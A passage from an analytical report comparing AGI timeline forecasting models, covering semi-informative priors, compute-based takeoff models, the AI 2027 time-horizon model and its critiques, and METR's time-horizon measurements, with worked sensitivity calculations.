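| First-trial probability (1/10,000 to 1/2) | 0.1% to 20% |

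The definition of a trial has the widest range in percentage points, but f has by far the widest range as a ratio, with a factor of about 200. Davidson warned readers not to trust these values, because every row except the last keeps f at 1/2. When f is that high, the failures since 1956 account for nearly all of the forecaster's doubt, so any input that changes the number of failures appears to have a large effect.

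At realistic values of f, the start year matters much less. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance by 2036 from 12% to 19% if f is 1/50 but leaves it at 1.5% if f is 1/1000. The definition of a trial still matters, with central estimates of 4%, 8% and 15% depending on the definition. Combining a high f with a late start and trials based on computation gives 28%, the highest figure in his summary of the inputs. Varying one input at a time from the central case would not produce this figure.

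### Disputes over the reference class

The value of f comes from *reference classes*, groups of past cases that resemble the development of AGI. Davidson's summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, gives the most weight to the class of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. The full version lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years.

The other classes mostly set upper limits. There have been perhaps two technological changes on the scale of AGI, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, which suggests an f below about 1/130. Famous mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

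A list of successes leaves out the failures. A median of 75 years would mean f = 1/76, but Davidson used 1/300, partly to correct for this bias. The correction quadruples the median a forecaster would have had in 1956, and Davidson had little data for deciding how large it should be. He also thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. Varying 1/300 by a factor of three puts the median wait anywhere between 163 and 963 years.

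Reviewers proposed comparisons with less promising goals, such as immortality or turning lead into gold. Davidson replied that those cases call for an earlier start, a lower f and more weight on impossibility, since no serious field is now pursuing them with expert agreement that they can be done. This is a fair defence of the formula, but it leaves the choice of inputs to the forecaster's judgement.

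A reader commenting on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should fit other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. Davidson had used this idea to limit f. If scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies and we should expect fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade, f has to be below about 1/100, though he had little confidence in the exact number.

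Another commenter, on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the framework, objected that there is no clear "first trial" and no sensible probability to give it. Davidson answers that a forecaster can do without trials and treat the result simply as a distribution over the total effort AGI will take. He adds that switching from yearly to monthly trials changes nothing important if f changes to match.

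He also tested a version in which AGI requires 100 separate achievements. With the chance of success in the first 100 years held fixed, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 6.9%. He expected any reasonable alternative to change the 2036 figure by less than a factor of two. That seems plausible for 2036, but the same limit doesn't hold for the median, which triples between the bottom row of the table of virtual successes and the row for v = 0.5.

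The framework's most serious limitation is the evidence it excludes. Davidson noted that someone looking at the AI systems of 2020 might rule out AGI before the end of 2025, which would cut his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Later evidence moved forecasters toward earlier dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, by early 2026 the central estimates of prediction markets and compute-based models were in the 2030s, and the latest large expert survey had a median of 2047. With yearly trials from 1956, no value of f can produce a median that early. Davidson intended the framework as a starting point, to be adjusted for what AI systems can actually do.

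## Compute-based models of 2023: the Full Takeoff Model and the Direct Approach

Two models from 2023 each changed a different half of Cotra's calculation. Tom Davidson's *Full Takeoff Model*, written for Open Philanthropy, kept Cotra's compute requirement but let AI speed up its own development. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* kept the extrapolated trends but estimated the requirement from the performance of language models.

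### How automation feeds back into research

Davidson mainly wanted to estimate the length of *takeoff*, which he defined as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted the tasks by their economic value in 2020.

Two uncertain quantities determine how much training computation is needed. The *training requirement* is the computation needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and Davidson's median for it was 10³⁶ FLOP. The *effective FLOP gap* is that requirement divided by the requirement for AI that can do 20% of the tasks. His best guess for the gap was 10⁴, so 10³² FLOP would be enough for the first 20%.

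The evidence for the size of the gap is weak. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation as training GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests 5 orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest about 2 orders of magnitude. If some tasks require training on months-long projects while the easiest 20% don't, the gap is more than 5. He considered anything from about 1 to 8 plausible.

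The model tracks the effective compute of the largest training run:

Effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

At each time step, the model converts effective compute into a share x of tasks that AI can do. Automating that share multiplies research output by at least 1/(1 − x), because people move to the remaining tasks. Under Davidson's best guess for how much those remaining tasks limit output, the multiplier is at most 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 20% of research tasks therefore speeds up research by a factor of 1.25 to 2, and automating 75% by a factor of 4 to 64. Faster research improves software and chips, which raises effective compute and therefore x. Investment also accelerates once AI can automate 6% of the economy's tasks.

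A toy version shows the size of the effect. Let u fall from 1 to 0 as AI takes over all the tasks. At a constant speed of 1, the last 80% of the distance takes 0.8 units of time. At a speed of 1/u, the same distance takes 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units, which is 2.5 times as fast. Davidson's full simulations gave about the same speed-up.

The gap has opposite effects on takeoff and on the AGI date. If the training requirement stays fixed, a wider gap means that AI starts helping with research earlier, so AGI arrives sooner, but takeoff lasts longer. Davidson's comparison with Cotra's model changes both quantities together:

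| Training requirement, FLOP | Gap | Cotra's trends | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 10³ | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 10⁴ | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 10⁶ | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the requirement a millionfold delays the date by 19 years with Cotra's trends and by 12 years with feedback. Part of that difference comes from the wider gap in the last row, so feedback reduces the date's sensitivity to the requirement by less than the table suggests.

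### The Monte Carlo results

Epoch AI programmed the model, put it online and described the main analysis in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The analysis summarises 10,000 samples of the parameters. For most parameters, Davidson chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half of the sampled values fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

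Unlike a lognormal fitted to two endpoints, this method keeps the parameter's median at the best guess, however far away the modeller puts either end. If the upper end of the gap's range rose from 8 to 12 orders of magnitude, the median draw would stay at 4, whereas the median of a lognormal fitted to the ends would rise from 4.5 to 6.5. The drawback is that no draw falls outside the range.

The exception is the training requirement, which Davidson sampled from Cotra's distribution, shifted up by one order of magnitude because AGI is a more demanding milestone than transformative AI. He also lowered from 10% to 4% the probability that AI needs more computation than evolution used. If simulation runs with requirements that high don't reach AGI this century, restoring the 10% would delay the median by less than two years.

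The second column below comes from a version with a median requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP. It lists dates for full automation of cognitive tasks, which in the main version are within half a year of the AGI dates.

| Percentile of runs | AGI, requirement about 10³⁶ FLOP | Full automation, requirement about 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029 | 2027 |
| 20th | 2032 | 2029 |
| 50th | 2043 | 2034 |
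| 80th | 2071 | 2044 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 2055 |

Lowering the requirement by five orders of magnitude brings the median forward by about 10 years and the 80th percentile by 26.

The mean AGI date in the main version is 2051. About 11% of the runs don't reach full automation before 2100, and the mean appears to count them as if they arrived in that year. Interpolating between the published percentiles gives a mean of about 2052 if those runs are counted that way and about 2046 if they are left out. The published mean is therefore a lower limit. If the late runs arrived in 2150 on average, the mean would be 2057, and if they arrived in 2500, it would be 2095. The median would be 2043 with any of these arrival dates.

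The takeoff results leave out the same runs, so their median of 2.9 years covers only runs that reach full automation by 2100. The missing runs probably have high requirements, which tend to go with wide gaps and slow takeoffs. If all of them had takeoffs longer than 2.9 years, the median over all runs would be about 3.5 years.

Davidson also rejected parameter combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development. He redrew every parameter except the training requirement until the combination passed. The rejections lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3, which is one reason the median takeoff is about 3 years, compared with about 5 in a single run using all the best guesses. The two methods give almost the same AGI date, 2043 and 2044, so comparing only the dates would miss the effect of sampling.

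### A ranking for takeoff

The parameter importance analysis is a one-at-a-time test that moves each parameter from its conservative to its aggressive value. Epoch AI calls it a "superficial sensitivity analysis". Davidson concluded that these parameters matter most for takeoff speed, in descending order:

1. The training requirement for AGI
2. The effective FLOP gap
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel, which limits how much faster progress gets when the research effort doubles
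4. The returns to software research
5. How much easier it is to automate AI research than the rest of the economy
6. How strongly the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research
7. How far longer thinking time can make up for a smaller training run

The order would probably be different for the AGI date. Including the last item on the list in the model brings Davidson's best-guess date forward by about five years. The gap, which ranks second, affects the date and takeoff in opposite directions, so its "aggressive" value for takeoff is conservative for the date.

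Changing one parameter at a time also hides an assumption in the code. The model computes the requirement for every level of automation from the training requirement R and the gap g. For example, AI that can do 5% of tasks needs R/g^(9.5/7) FLOP. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times as much computation, but still thinks that 10³² FLOP is enough for the first 20%. R becomes 10³⁹ and g becomes 10⁷. The requirement for 5% then falls from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so investors start spending heavily about 2.4 years earlier, although the forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks. If the code is changed to hold the early requirements fixed, takeoff in this case lengthens from about 8.6 years to 11. Neither the ranking nor the Monte Carlo could reveal this, because both hold the exponent 9.5/7, a hyperparameter, fixed.

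### What faster progress did to the median

According to the AI Futures Project, which later built a similar model, the Full Takeoff Model gave an AGI date of 2040 with Davidson's settings. Both computation and algorithms then improved faster than he expected. With updated inputs, the median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Correcting the inputs moved the median to 2030, which is at about the 13th percentile in the published Monte Carlo table. Davidson had followed Cotra in assuming that AI software takes 2.5 years to double in efficiency, although most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years. He noted that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by 2 to 5 years. That estimate covers only part of the later correction, which also included faster growth in computation.

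### From a scaling law to an upper bound

The Direct Approach starts from a *scaling law*, a formula for how a language model's errors shrink as developers use more computation. DeepMind fitted the one it uses, known as the Chinchilla law, to over 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average error in predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word), N is the number of parameters in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable.

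The excess error, L − E, measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge trying to tell the model's text from a human's. Going from even odds to 90% certainty takes ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units of evidence, so the judge needs about 2.2/(L − E) tokens. Human judges need that number multiplied by a *slowdown factor*. If they still can't tell the difference after reading a whole scientific paper, the approach treats the model as able to do science at a human level, which would make it transformative.

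Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* takes its two judgement-based inputs, the length of text that has to pass as human and the slowdown factor, from internal polls. The length has an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and the slowdown factor has a median of 53. With both at their medians, the excess error can be at most 0.0055. Under the original Chinchilla law, reaching that error requires about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP if developers divide the computation optimally between network size and data.

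That number is an upper bound, because imitating human text perfectly may be harder than doing science well. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* points out that a model can be superhuman and still easy to tell from a human. Epoch AI thought the true requirement was probably within a few orders of magnitude of the bound, so it moved the whole distribution towards 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time. It did this by multiplying each requirement's distance from 10²⁵, in orders of magnitude, by 5/7, which turns 10³⁹ into 10³⁵ and the 3 × 10³⁴ above into about 5 × 10³¹. A further update lowers the probability of requirements that existing training runs had already met.

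The fraction 5/7 is a judgement about how loose the bound is, and no measurement supports that exact value. With it, the latest version of the model gives a median of 2029, a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th percentile of 2084. The cumulative probability is 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The curve is so flat at the end that lowering it by two percentage points would push the 90th percentile past 2100 but barely move the median.

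Before January 2024, Epoch AI's graphs showed the distribution only for runs with an arrival date this century. If 9% of a model's runs have a later arrival date or none, the median of such a graph is the 45.5th percentile of all runs.

### Tests of the judgement inputs

The law makes the required computation extremely sensitive to both judgement inputs. With the original exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, it grows as the 6.5th power of 1/(L − E). Making the target text ten times as long, or the slowdown factor ten times smaller, therefore raises the required computation by 6.5 orders of magnitude, or 4.7 after the adjustment by 5/7.

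Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) reports an independent test of the interactive version, which then had a default median of 2033. The middle column below is a rough calculation from the law and the 5/7 adjustment.

| Change to the inputs | Rise in the requirement, orders of magnitude | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor of 5 to 100 instead of 6.6 to 433 | 1.8 | 2039 |
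| Target text ten times as long | 4.7 | 2057 |
| Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 5.7 | 2076 |

The second row mostly changes the upper end of a range. Because the distribution is lognormal, this change lowers the median slowdown factor from 53 to 22 and delays the date by six years. The delays grow further down the table because spending and algorithmic progress slow as they approach their assumed limits.

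Changes in the other direction had much less effect. The earliest median Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025, because the model assumes that training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP haven't been enough. The organization's staff found none of the values they tried wildly implausible. Nobody had measured the slowdown factor for trained judges, although Epoch AI had described an experiment that could measure it.

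The scaling law is itself uncertain. In April 2024, Epoch AI researchers reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph and refitted the law. They got a β of 0.37 instead of 0.28 and argued that DeepMind's confidence intervals were far too narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 data points, and DeepMind probably had about 400.

Convergence Analysis put the new values into a separate Python notebook version of the model. The median requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP and the median date from 2054 to 2044. The new fit left out five outlying data points. Including them raises β to 0.45 and makes the dates even earlier. Five points out of a few hundred can noticeably move the forecast because the model extrapolates the curve across many orders of magnitude.

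Subtracting the same ten years from the interactive model's median would be wrong, because that median was already close to the earliest date the model allows. Even with the same scaling law, the notebook gives a date 21 years later than the interactive version does. Convergence Analysis suspected that the two versions use different judgement inputs and build the requirement distribution differently. If so, those choices shift the date about twice as much as the correction to the scaling law does.

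### Swapping in other forecasters' inputs

Hadshar tested the Direct Approach with forecasts from the 2022 tournament, as she had done with Cotra's model. She replaced the inputs for spending and algorithmic progress, once with the superforecasters' answers and once with the experts', and again left the training requirement unchanged.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
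| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% |
| Median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Spending growth was the biggest cause of the difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Their effects are similar because the superforecasters' midpoint for each lowers the growth of effective compute by a little under 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. The starting cost matters less, since $35 million is only a quarter of an order of magnitude below $60 million.

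The forecasters' ranges are 90% intervals, but the model takes 80% intervals as inputs. This mismatch makes the input distributions too wide without shifting their centers.

Each figure is an average of five runs, because the model's output varied between runs. Three of the roughly 50 runs gave a median after 2100, decades later than the others. After consulting Epoch AI, Hadshar excluded them as a probable glitch. That seems right, because random sampling can't plausibly push the median past 2100 when about two-thirds or more of the simulated arrival dates fall before then.

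A Monte Carlo simulation using Epoch AI's range for spending growth would rarely sample values the superforecasters consider plausible, because only about 1% of draws fall below 11% a year, the top of the superforecasters' range. The simulation measures the spread of dates for someone who accepts the input ranges, so the swap is a separate test of how the dates change for someone who rejects them.

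In October 2023 Epoch AI also rejected its own range for spending growth, raising it to between 146% and 246% a year after deciding to use the trend for all significant training runs instead of only the very largest. The old distribution gave growth above 146% a chance of about 1 in 10,000. Epoch AI revised its range for algorithmic progress as well. The default median went from 2036 in Hadshar's test to 2029 in the latest version, whereas more simulations with the old ranges would only have estimated the old median more precisely.

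A swap has a different weakness, since it tests only the inputs for which someone has another estimate. Even with the superforecasters' inputs, the Direct Approach gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. With the experts' inputs it gives 65%, while the experts gave 16%. Most of that disagreement is probably about the training requirement and whether meeting it would transform the economy, and the swap changed neither.

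## The AI 2027 time-horizon model (2025): a curve that reaches infinity

Lifland and Jurkovic published the *time-horizon extension* model in April 2025 to support *AI 2027*. It extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, whereas the compute-based models forecast how much computation developers will have. In almost half of its runs, the extrapolated length reaches infinity, usually within a few years.

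### From 15 minutes to ten years

The model starts from 15 minutes, METR's estimate of the 80% time horizon for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lifland and Jurkovic agreed on most of the other inputs but disagreed on the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. The ranges below are 80% intervals.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
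| Horizon needed for a superhuman coder | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Chance that the doubling time stays constant | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |

A year in this table means 2,000 hours of work, so Lifland's ten years is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the starting horizon. Getting there takes log₂ 80,000 ≈ 16.3 doublings, or 73 months at a constant 4.5 months per doubling.

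The model then adds about 4 months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about 1 month because companies have better AIs internally than they have released. It also shortens the remaining time to account for AI speeding up AI research. Lifland's inputs gave a median of August 2027 and an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

On the accelerating curve, the first doubling takes T months, the second takes T × d and the third takes T × d², where T is 4.5 and d is 0.9. The time for n doublings is:

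S = T + Td + Td² + … + Tdⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying every term by d gives the same list without the first term, T, and with a new last term, Tdⁿ. Subtracting the second list from the first leaves S − dS = T − Tdⁿ, so:

S = T(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

As n grows, dⁿ shrinks towards zero, so S approaches but never exceeds T/(1 − d), which is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit between April 2025 and January 2029.

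The write-up described this curve in words, without an equation. In June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym, derived the horizon H after t months from the series. With the model's values it comes to roughly:

H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

Halfway through the 45 months, the time horizon is 24 hours of work. With 4.5 months left, it is about 470 years of work. The formula returns a complex number for a date in 2030 because the curve reaches infinity before then.

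Neither the starting horizon nor the threshold appears in T/(1 − d). As titotal pointed out, even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a threshold of a trillion years, the curve would still cross the threshold before the end of 2029. By the formula for S, the crossing would come about two hours before the end of the 45 months.

A curve that reaches infinity can be a reasonable approximation over a short stretch, and the model uses only the part below the threshold. On the accelerating curve, a ten-year horizon arrives after 37 months, eight months before the curve reaches infinity. But the curve is so steep by then that changing the inputs meant to determine the date barely changes it.

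### A threshold that barely matters

In the code, Lifland's threshold range is 1 to 14,400 months, which gives a median of √14,400 = 120 months, matching the ten years in the write-up.

A tenfold higher upper end delays the date by about 7.5 months if the doubling time is constant, but by only 1.3 months on the accelerating curve, because each doubling takes less than a month by then.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of d, always with a first doubling of 4.5 months and no speed-up from AI.

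| d | Months until infinity | Months until a ten-year horizon | Months added by a tenfold higher upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 30 | 28 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 37 | 1.3 |
| 0.95 | 90 | 51 | 3.2 |
| 1 | never | 73 | 7.5 |

When d is 0.9, raising the threshold from one end of Lifland's interval (1 month) to the other (1,200 years) lengthens the wait only from 28 months to 41. With a constant doubling time, the same change lengthens it from 42 months to 104.

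The two forecasters' central thresholds differ by a factor of about 80. This puts their dates 28 months apart on the exponential curve, but less than 8 months apart on the accelerating curve. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the method's two biggest limitations were the disagreement over the required capability and the difficulty of choosing the accelerating curve's shape. The accelerating curve hides that disagreement, since a reader who sees only the output could easily think the forecasters nearly agree about what a superhuman coder has to be able to do.

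The doubling time, T, has much more influence, because the 45-month limit is ten times T. METR had measured a doubling time of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months for the period since 2024, the latter from only a few data points. The curve would reach infinity in early 2031 with a 7-month doubling time and in March 2028 with a 3.5-month one. Lifland and Jurkovic's 4.5 months is a judgement about how much weight to give each period.

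### The run that started at 15 nanoseconds

A Reddit user tested the code by lowering the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion, from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. According to titotal, the model then gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder and 2035 as the median.

The change adds about 36 doublings, which take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. On the accelerating curve, they delay a ten-year horizon by only 8 months, from 37 months to 45. The accelerating runs therefore stay clustered in the first few years and produce the early peak, while the other runs shift much later.

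The median falls between the two groups. With Lifland's weights, 45% of runs follow the accelerating curve, and nearly all of those reach the milestone by 2035. Only about one in eight of the exponential runs has to reach it by then to bring the total to 50%. A small change in the weight on acceleration can therefore move the median a long way.

The next table shows this with approximate figures from a simplified version of the model, which uses Lifland's ranges for the threshold and the doubling time but leaves out the speed-up from AI and the final adjustments. The slowing curve keeps its 10% weight, and any weight taken from one of the other two curves goes to the other.

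| Weight on the accelerating curve | Median wait, starting from 15 minutes | Median wait, starting from 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5.0 years | 15 years |
| 45% | 4.6 years | 11.5 years |
| 55% | 4.2 years | 7.4 years |

Shifting ten percentage points of weight changes the median by about five months when the model begins at the real starting horizon, but by about four years when it begins at 15 nanoseconds. The 2035 median is therefore a poor guide to how the model responds to its starting horizon. The same test with 55% weight on acceleration would have produced a much earlier date and a much more alarming result.

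Lifland preferred a second model in the same write-up, which depends less on the curve. It uses the time-horizon trend only to estimate how long the horizon takes to grow from about 3 hours to about 90 hours, and adds separate estimates for the remaining obstacles. That growth requires about five doublings. If the first takes 3 months, all five take 15 months at a constant pace and 12 months with d at 0.9, so the point where the curve reaches infinity is too far beyond this range to matter much.

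### Shifting the curve to the right

Lifland and his co-forecasters replied that the 15-nanosecond test should not change the starting horizon alone. They argued that how easily AI achieves the next doubling depends on how capable it already is, so if growth accelerates, a less capable AI should also be doubling its horizon more slowly. Someone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore lengthen the first doubling time, so that the doubling time has fallen to 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. This shifts the whole curve to the right on a graph.

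If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the doubling that starts at 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, then the doubling that starts at 15 nanoseconds takes 4.5/0.9³⁶ months, or about 16 years. The curve then takes about 160 years to reach 15 minutes and another 45 months to reach infinity. When the first doubling time is adjusted for the starting horizon in this way, the accelerating curve is far more sensitive to that horizon than the exponential one, which goes from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes in 13 years.

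This is a good answer to the charge that the curve is absurd. A forecaster in a world with 15-nanosecond AI would have no reason to expect the 4.5-month doubling time that the test assumed. But the original code didn't connect the two inputs, so anyone who changed the starting horizon had to know to change the doubling time too. Lifland's May 2025 update partly fixed this by making acceleration more likely at longer horizons. He added that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should extend that schedule.

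The shift makes no difference to a forecast that starts from today's measurements. If METR has measured both the current horizon and the current doubling time, the limit is still T/(1 − d) from now. The threshold also still hardly matters on the accelerating curve, because raising it doesn't change the doubling time measured today.

Restarting the model after a year shows the same dependence. On the accelerating curve, the doubling time should have fallen from 4.5 months to 3.3 by then, leaving 33 months until the horizon reaches infinity. If a forecaster measures 4.5 months again and keeps d at 0.9, the model puts infinity 45 months away again, a year later than it first predicted, regardless of how much the horizon grew during that year.

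### Two inputs without ranges

Neither the starting horizon nor the 10% had a range in the April model. titotal objected to both omissions, especially the second, since the rate of acceleration is one of the most influential parameters. The settings file had an entry for a range of accelerations, but it was marked as unused.

Lifland and his co-forecasters thought a range for the starting horizon was plausible but would have little effect. The arithmetic supports this for ordinary measurement error. If the true horizon was 7.5 minutes and the doubling time was still 4.5 months, a ten-year horizon would arrive 4.5 months later on the exponential curve and less than a month later on the accelerating one.

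The case for leaving out a range for the 10% is much weaker. Lifland told AXRP that he had set d crudely, at a value that seemed "roughly reasonable". Lowering d to 0.85 brings a ten-year horizon forward by 9 months, and raising it to 0.95 delays it by 14 months, as the table of d values shows. According to the graph on the *AI 2027* website, each doubling was 15% easier, although the model used 10%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, using 15% would make the curve reach infinity after 30 months instead of 45. Lifland explained to titotal that the graph was only meant to give a rough sense of the model.

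In May 2025 Lifland added uncertainty about the rate of acceleration, and the median moved by only one month. The parameter could still matter, because widening the range around the same central guess doesn't show how the median would change with a different central guess.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked about such a person. If somebody with other intuitions could also fit the past data and put infinity in 2045 instead of 2027, would that forecast be just as legitimate? Lifland called this dependence on intuition unavoidable until forecasters agree on a trend to extrapolate and on what its levels mean. (Rival curves do fit METR's data about equally well.)

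A small change to the model gives Filan's date. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity around the start of 2045 if each doubling takes 1.9% less time than the last, instead of 10% less. The curve still reaches a ten-year horizon in 2030, because it stays close to an exponential for many doublings. This change delays infinity by 16 years and the ten-year horizon by a little over two, so a critic who objects only to the infinity can overstate how much the forecast depends on it.

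Lifland split his weight evenly between the exponential and accelerating curves for a similar reason. He told AXRP that acceleration seemed right to him, mainly because an AI better than people at every task should have no finite horizon, but that the data gave it little support and other people disagreed. The 45% was a compromise.

### The speed-up bug

Acceleration of the time horizon is separate from the speed-up that AI gives to AI research. The model applies this speed-up to every run, so even the "exponential" runs grow faster than exponentially in calendar time.

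The model applies the speed-up as a multiplier on algorithmic progress. In Lifland's median case, the multiplier rises from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Algorithms account for half of AI progress and computation for the other half. AI doesn't accelerate the computation half, so the overall speed is the average of the multiplier and 1.

Lifland meant the *gain* from AI, which is the multiplier minus 1, to grow exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway to the milestone, the multiplier would then be:

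1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The code instead made the multiplier itself grow exponentially, which gives:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Both versions start and end at the same values but differ in between, so checking the endpoints wouldn't reveal the mistake. With these median values, the speed-up shortens the wait to 65% of its original length in the intended version and to 52% in the published one. The bug makes the date about 5 months too early in a typical accelerating run and about 10 months too early in a typical exponential run.

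titotal exposed the problem by running the equation backwards. For 2022 it gave a multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools had been slowing research down. It also implied that progress had become 66% faster since 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The intended formula can't fall below 1, however far back it runs. Lifland and Jurkovic later added a note to their write-up saying that the bug had moved the median by about 9 months.

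### From August 2027 to November 2029

Before titotal's critique appeared, Lifland had revised the model in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. The table shows how much each change, including the later bug fix, delayed the time-horizon model's median.

| Change | Delay, in months |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to software research | 13 |
| Correcting the speed-up bug | 9 |
| Acceleration that can begin at a later horizon | 5 |
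| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 |
| Uncertainty about the 10% | 1 |
| New forecasts of research staff and computation | 0 |
| A larger starting share for software | −1 |

The effects don't add up exactly, partly because of sampling noise. Together, the May changes moved the median 18 months later, to February 2029, and the upper end of the 80% interval from 2039 to 2052. Correcting the bug as well moved the median to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

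The largest correction fixed a conceptual mistake. In the April model, if AI made researchers twice as productive, algorithms improved twice as fast from then on. Lifland told AXRP that this is wrong because each improvement leaves fewer easy ones to find. In his extreme example, an AI that multiplied research speed by a million would still make very little progress if algorithms were already close to their limit.

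Lifland and his co-forecasters described a revision of this size as normal in a young field and stressed that 30% is still a substantial probability. That is a fair defence of *AI 2027*, which required only that 2027 be plausible. It is a weaker defence of the model's 80% interval, which ran from October 2025 to 2039. Despite its width, the interval reflects only uncertainty about the inputs, because every run used the same faulty speed-up equations.

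Most of the 27-month delay came from the treatment of AI's help with research. Much less came from the accelerating curve, which attracted most of the criticism. AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that this model's successor predicted full coding automation about three to five years later, also in significant part because it assumed smaller research speed-ups before that point.

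## METR's time-horizon data: curves that fit the past equally well

The AI 2027 model's starting horizon, and much of the evidence for its doubling time, came from METR's tests of AI systems on software tasks. The errors in those measurements are large, but most of them move a forecast by only a few months. Forecasters also have to choose which curve to fit to the measurements and extend into the future, and that choice can move a forecast by years.

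### How METR estimates a horizon

For most of 2026, METR's test suite had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates the time.

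Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to that model's results:

P(success) = σ( β × (log h − log t) )

Here t is the time the task takes a person. The fit chooses h and β separately for each AI model. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and it determines the 80% horizon:

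80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, so β is about 0.6. With the same h and a β of 1, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours. METR warns that because only two parameters describe the whole curve, an AI model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

METR then plots the horizons against release dates and fits a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The seven-month doubling time that Lifland and Jurkovic considered comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method. The doubling time depends on which years the line covers, as METR reported when it enlarged its task suite in early 2026. The dates below come from extending each line from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a 50% horizon of 5 hours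 20 minutes. A month is 167 working hours, and 125 years is roughly the horizon that the AI Futures Model requires for an automated coder.

| Models included | Doubling time | 1-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 | March 2034 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | June 2031 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | September 2029 |

The choice of tasks can also change the slope of the trend line. When METR expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Because the early estimates fell and the later ones rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

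### How far modelling choices move one horizon

In March 2026 METR published a study of its own modelling choices. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was so close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite that the data barely constrained the upper part of its curve.

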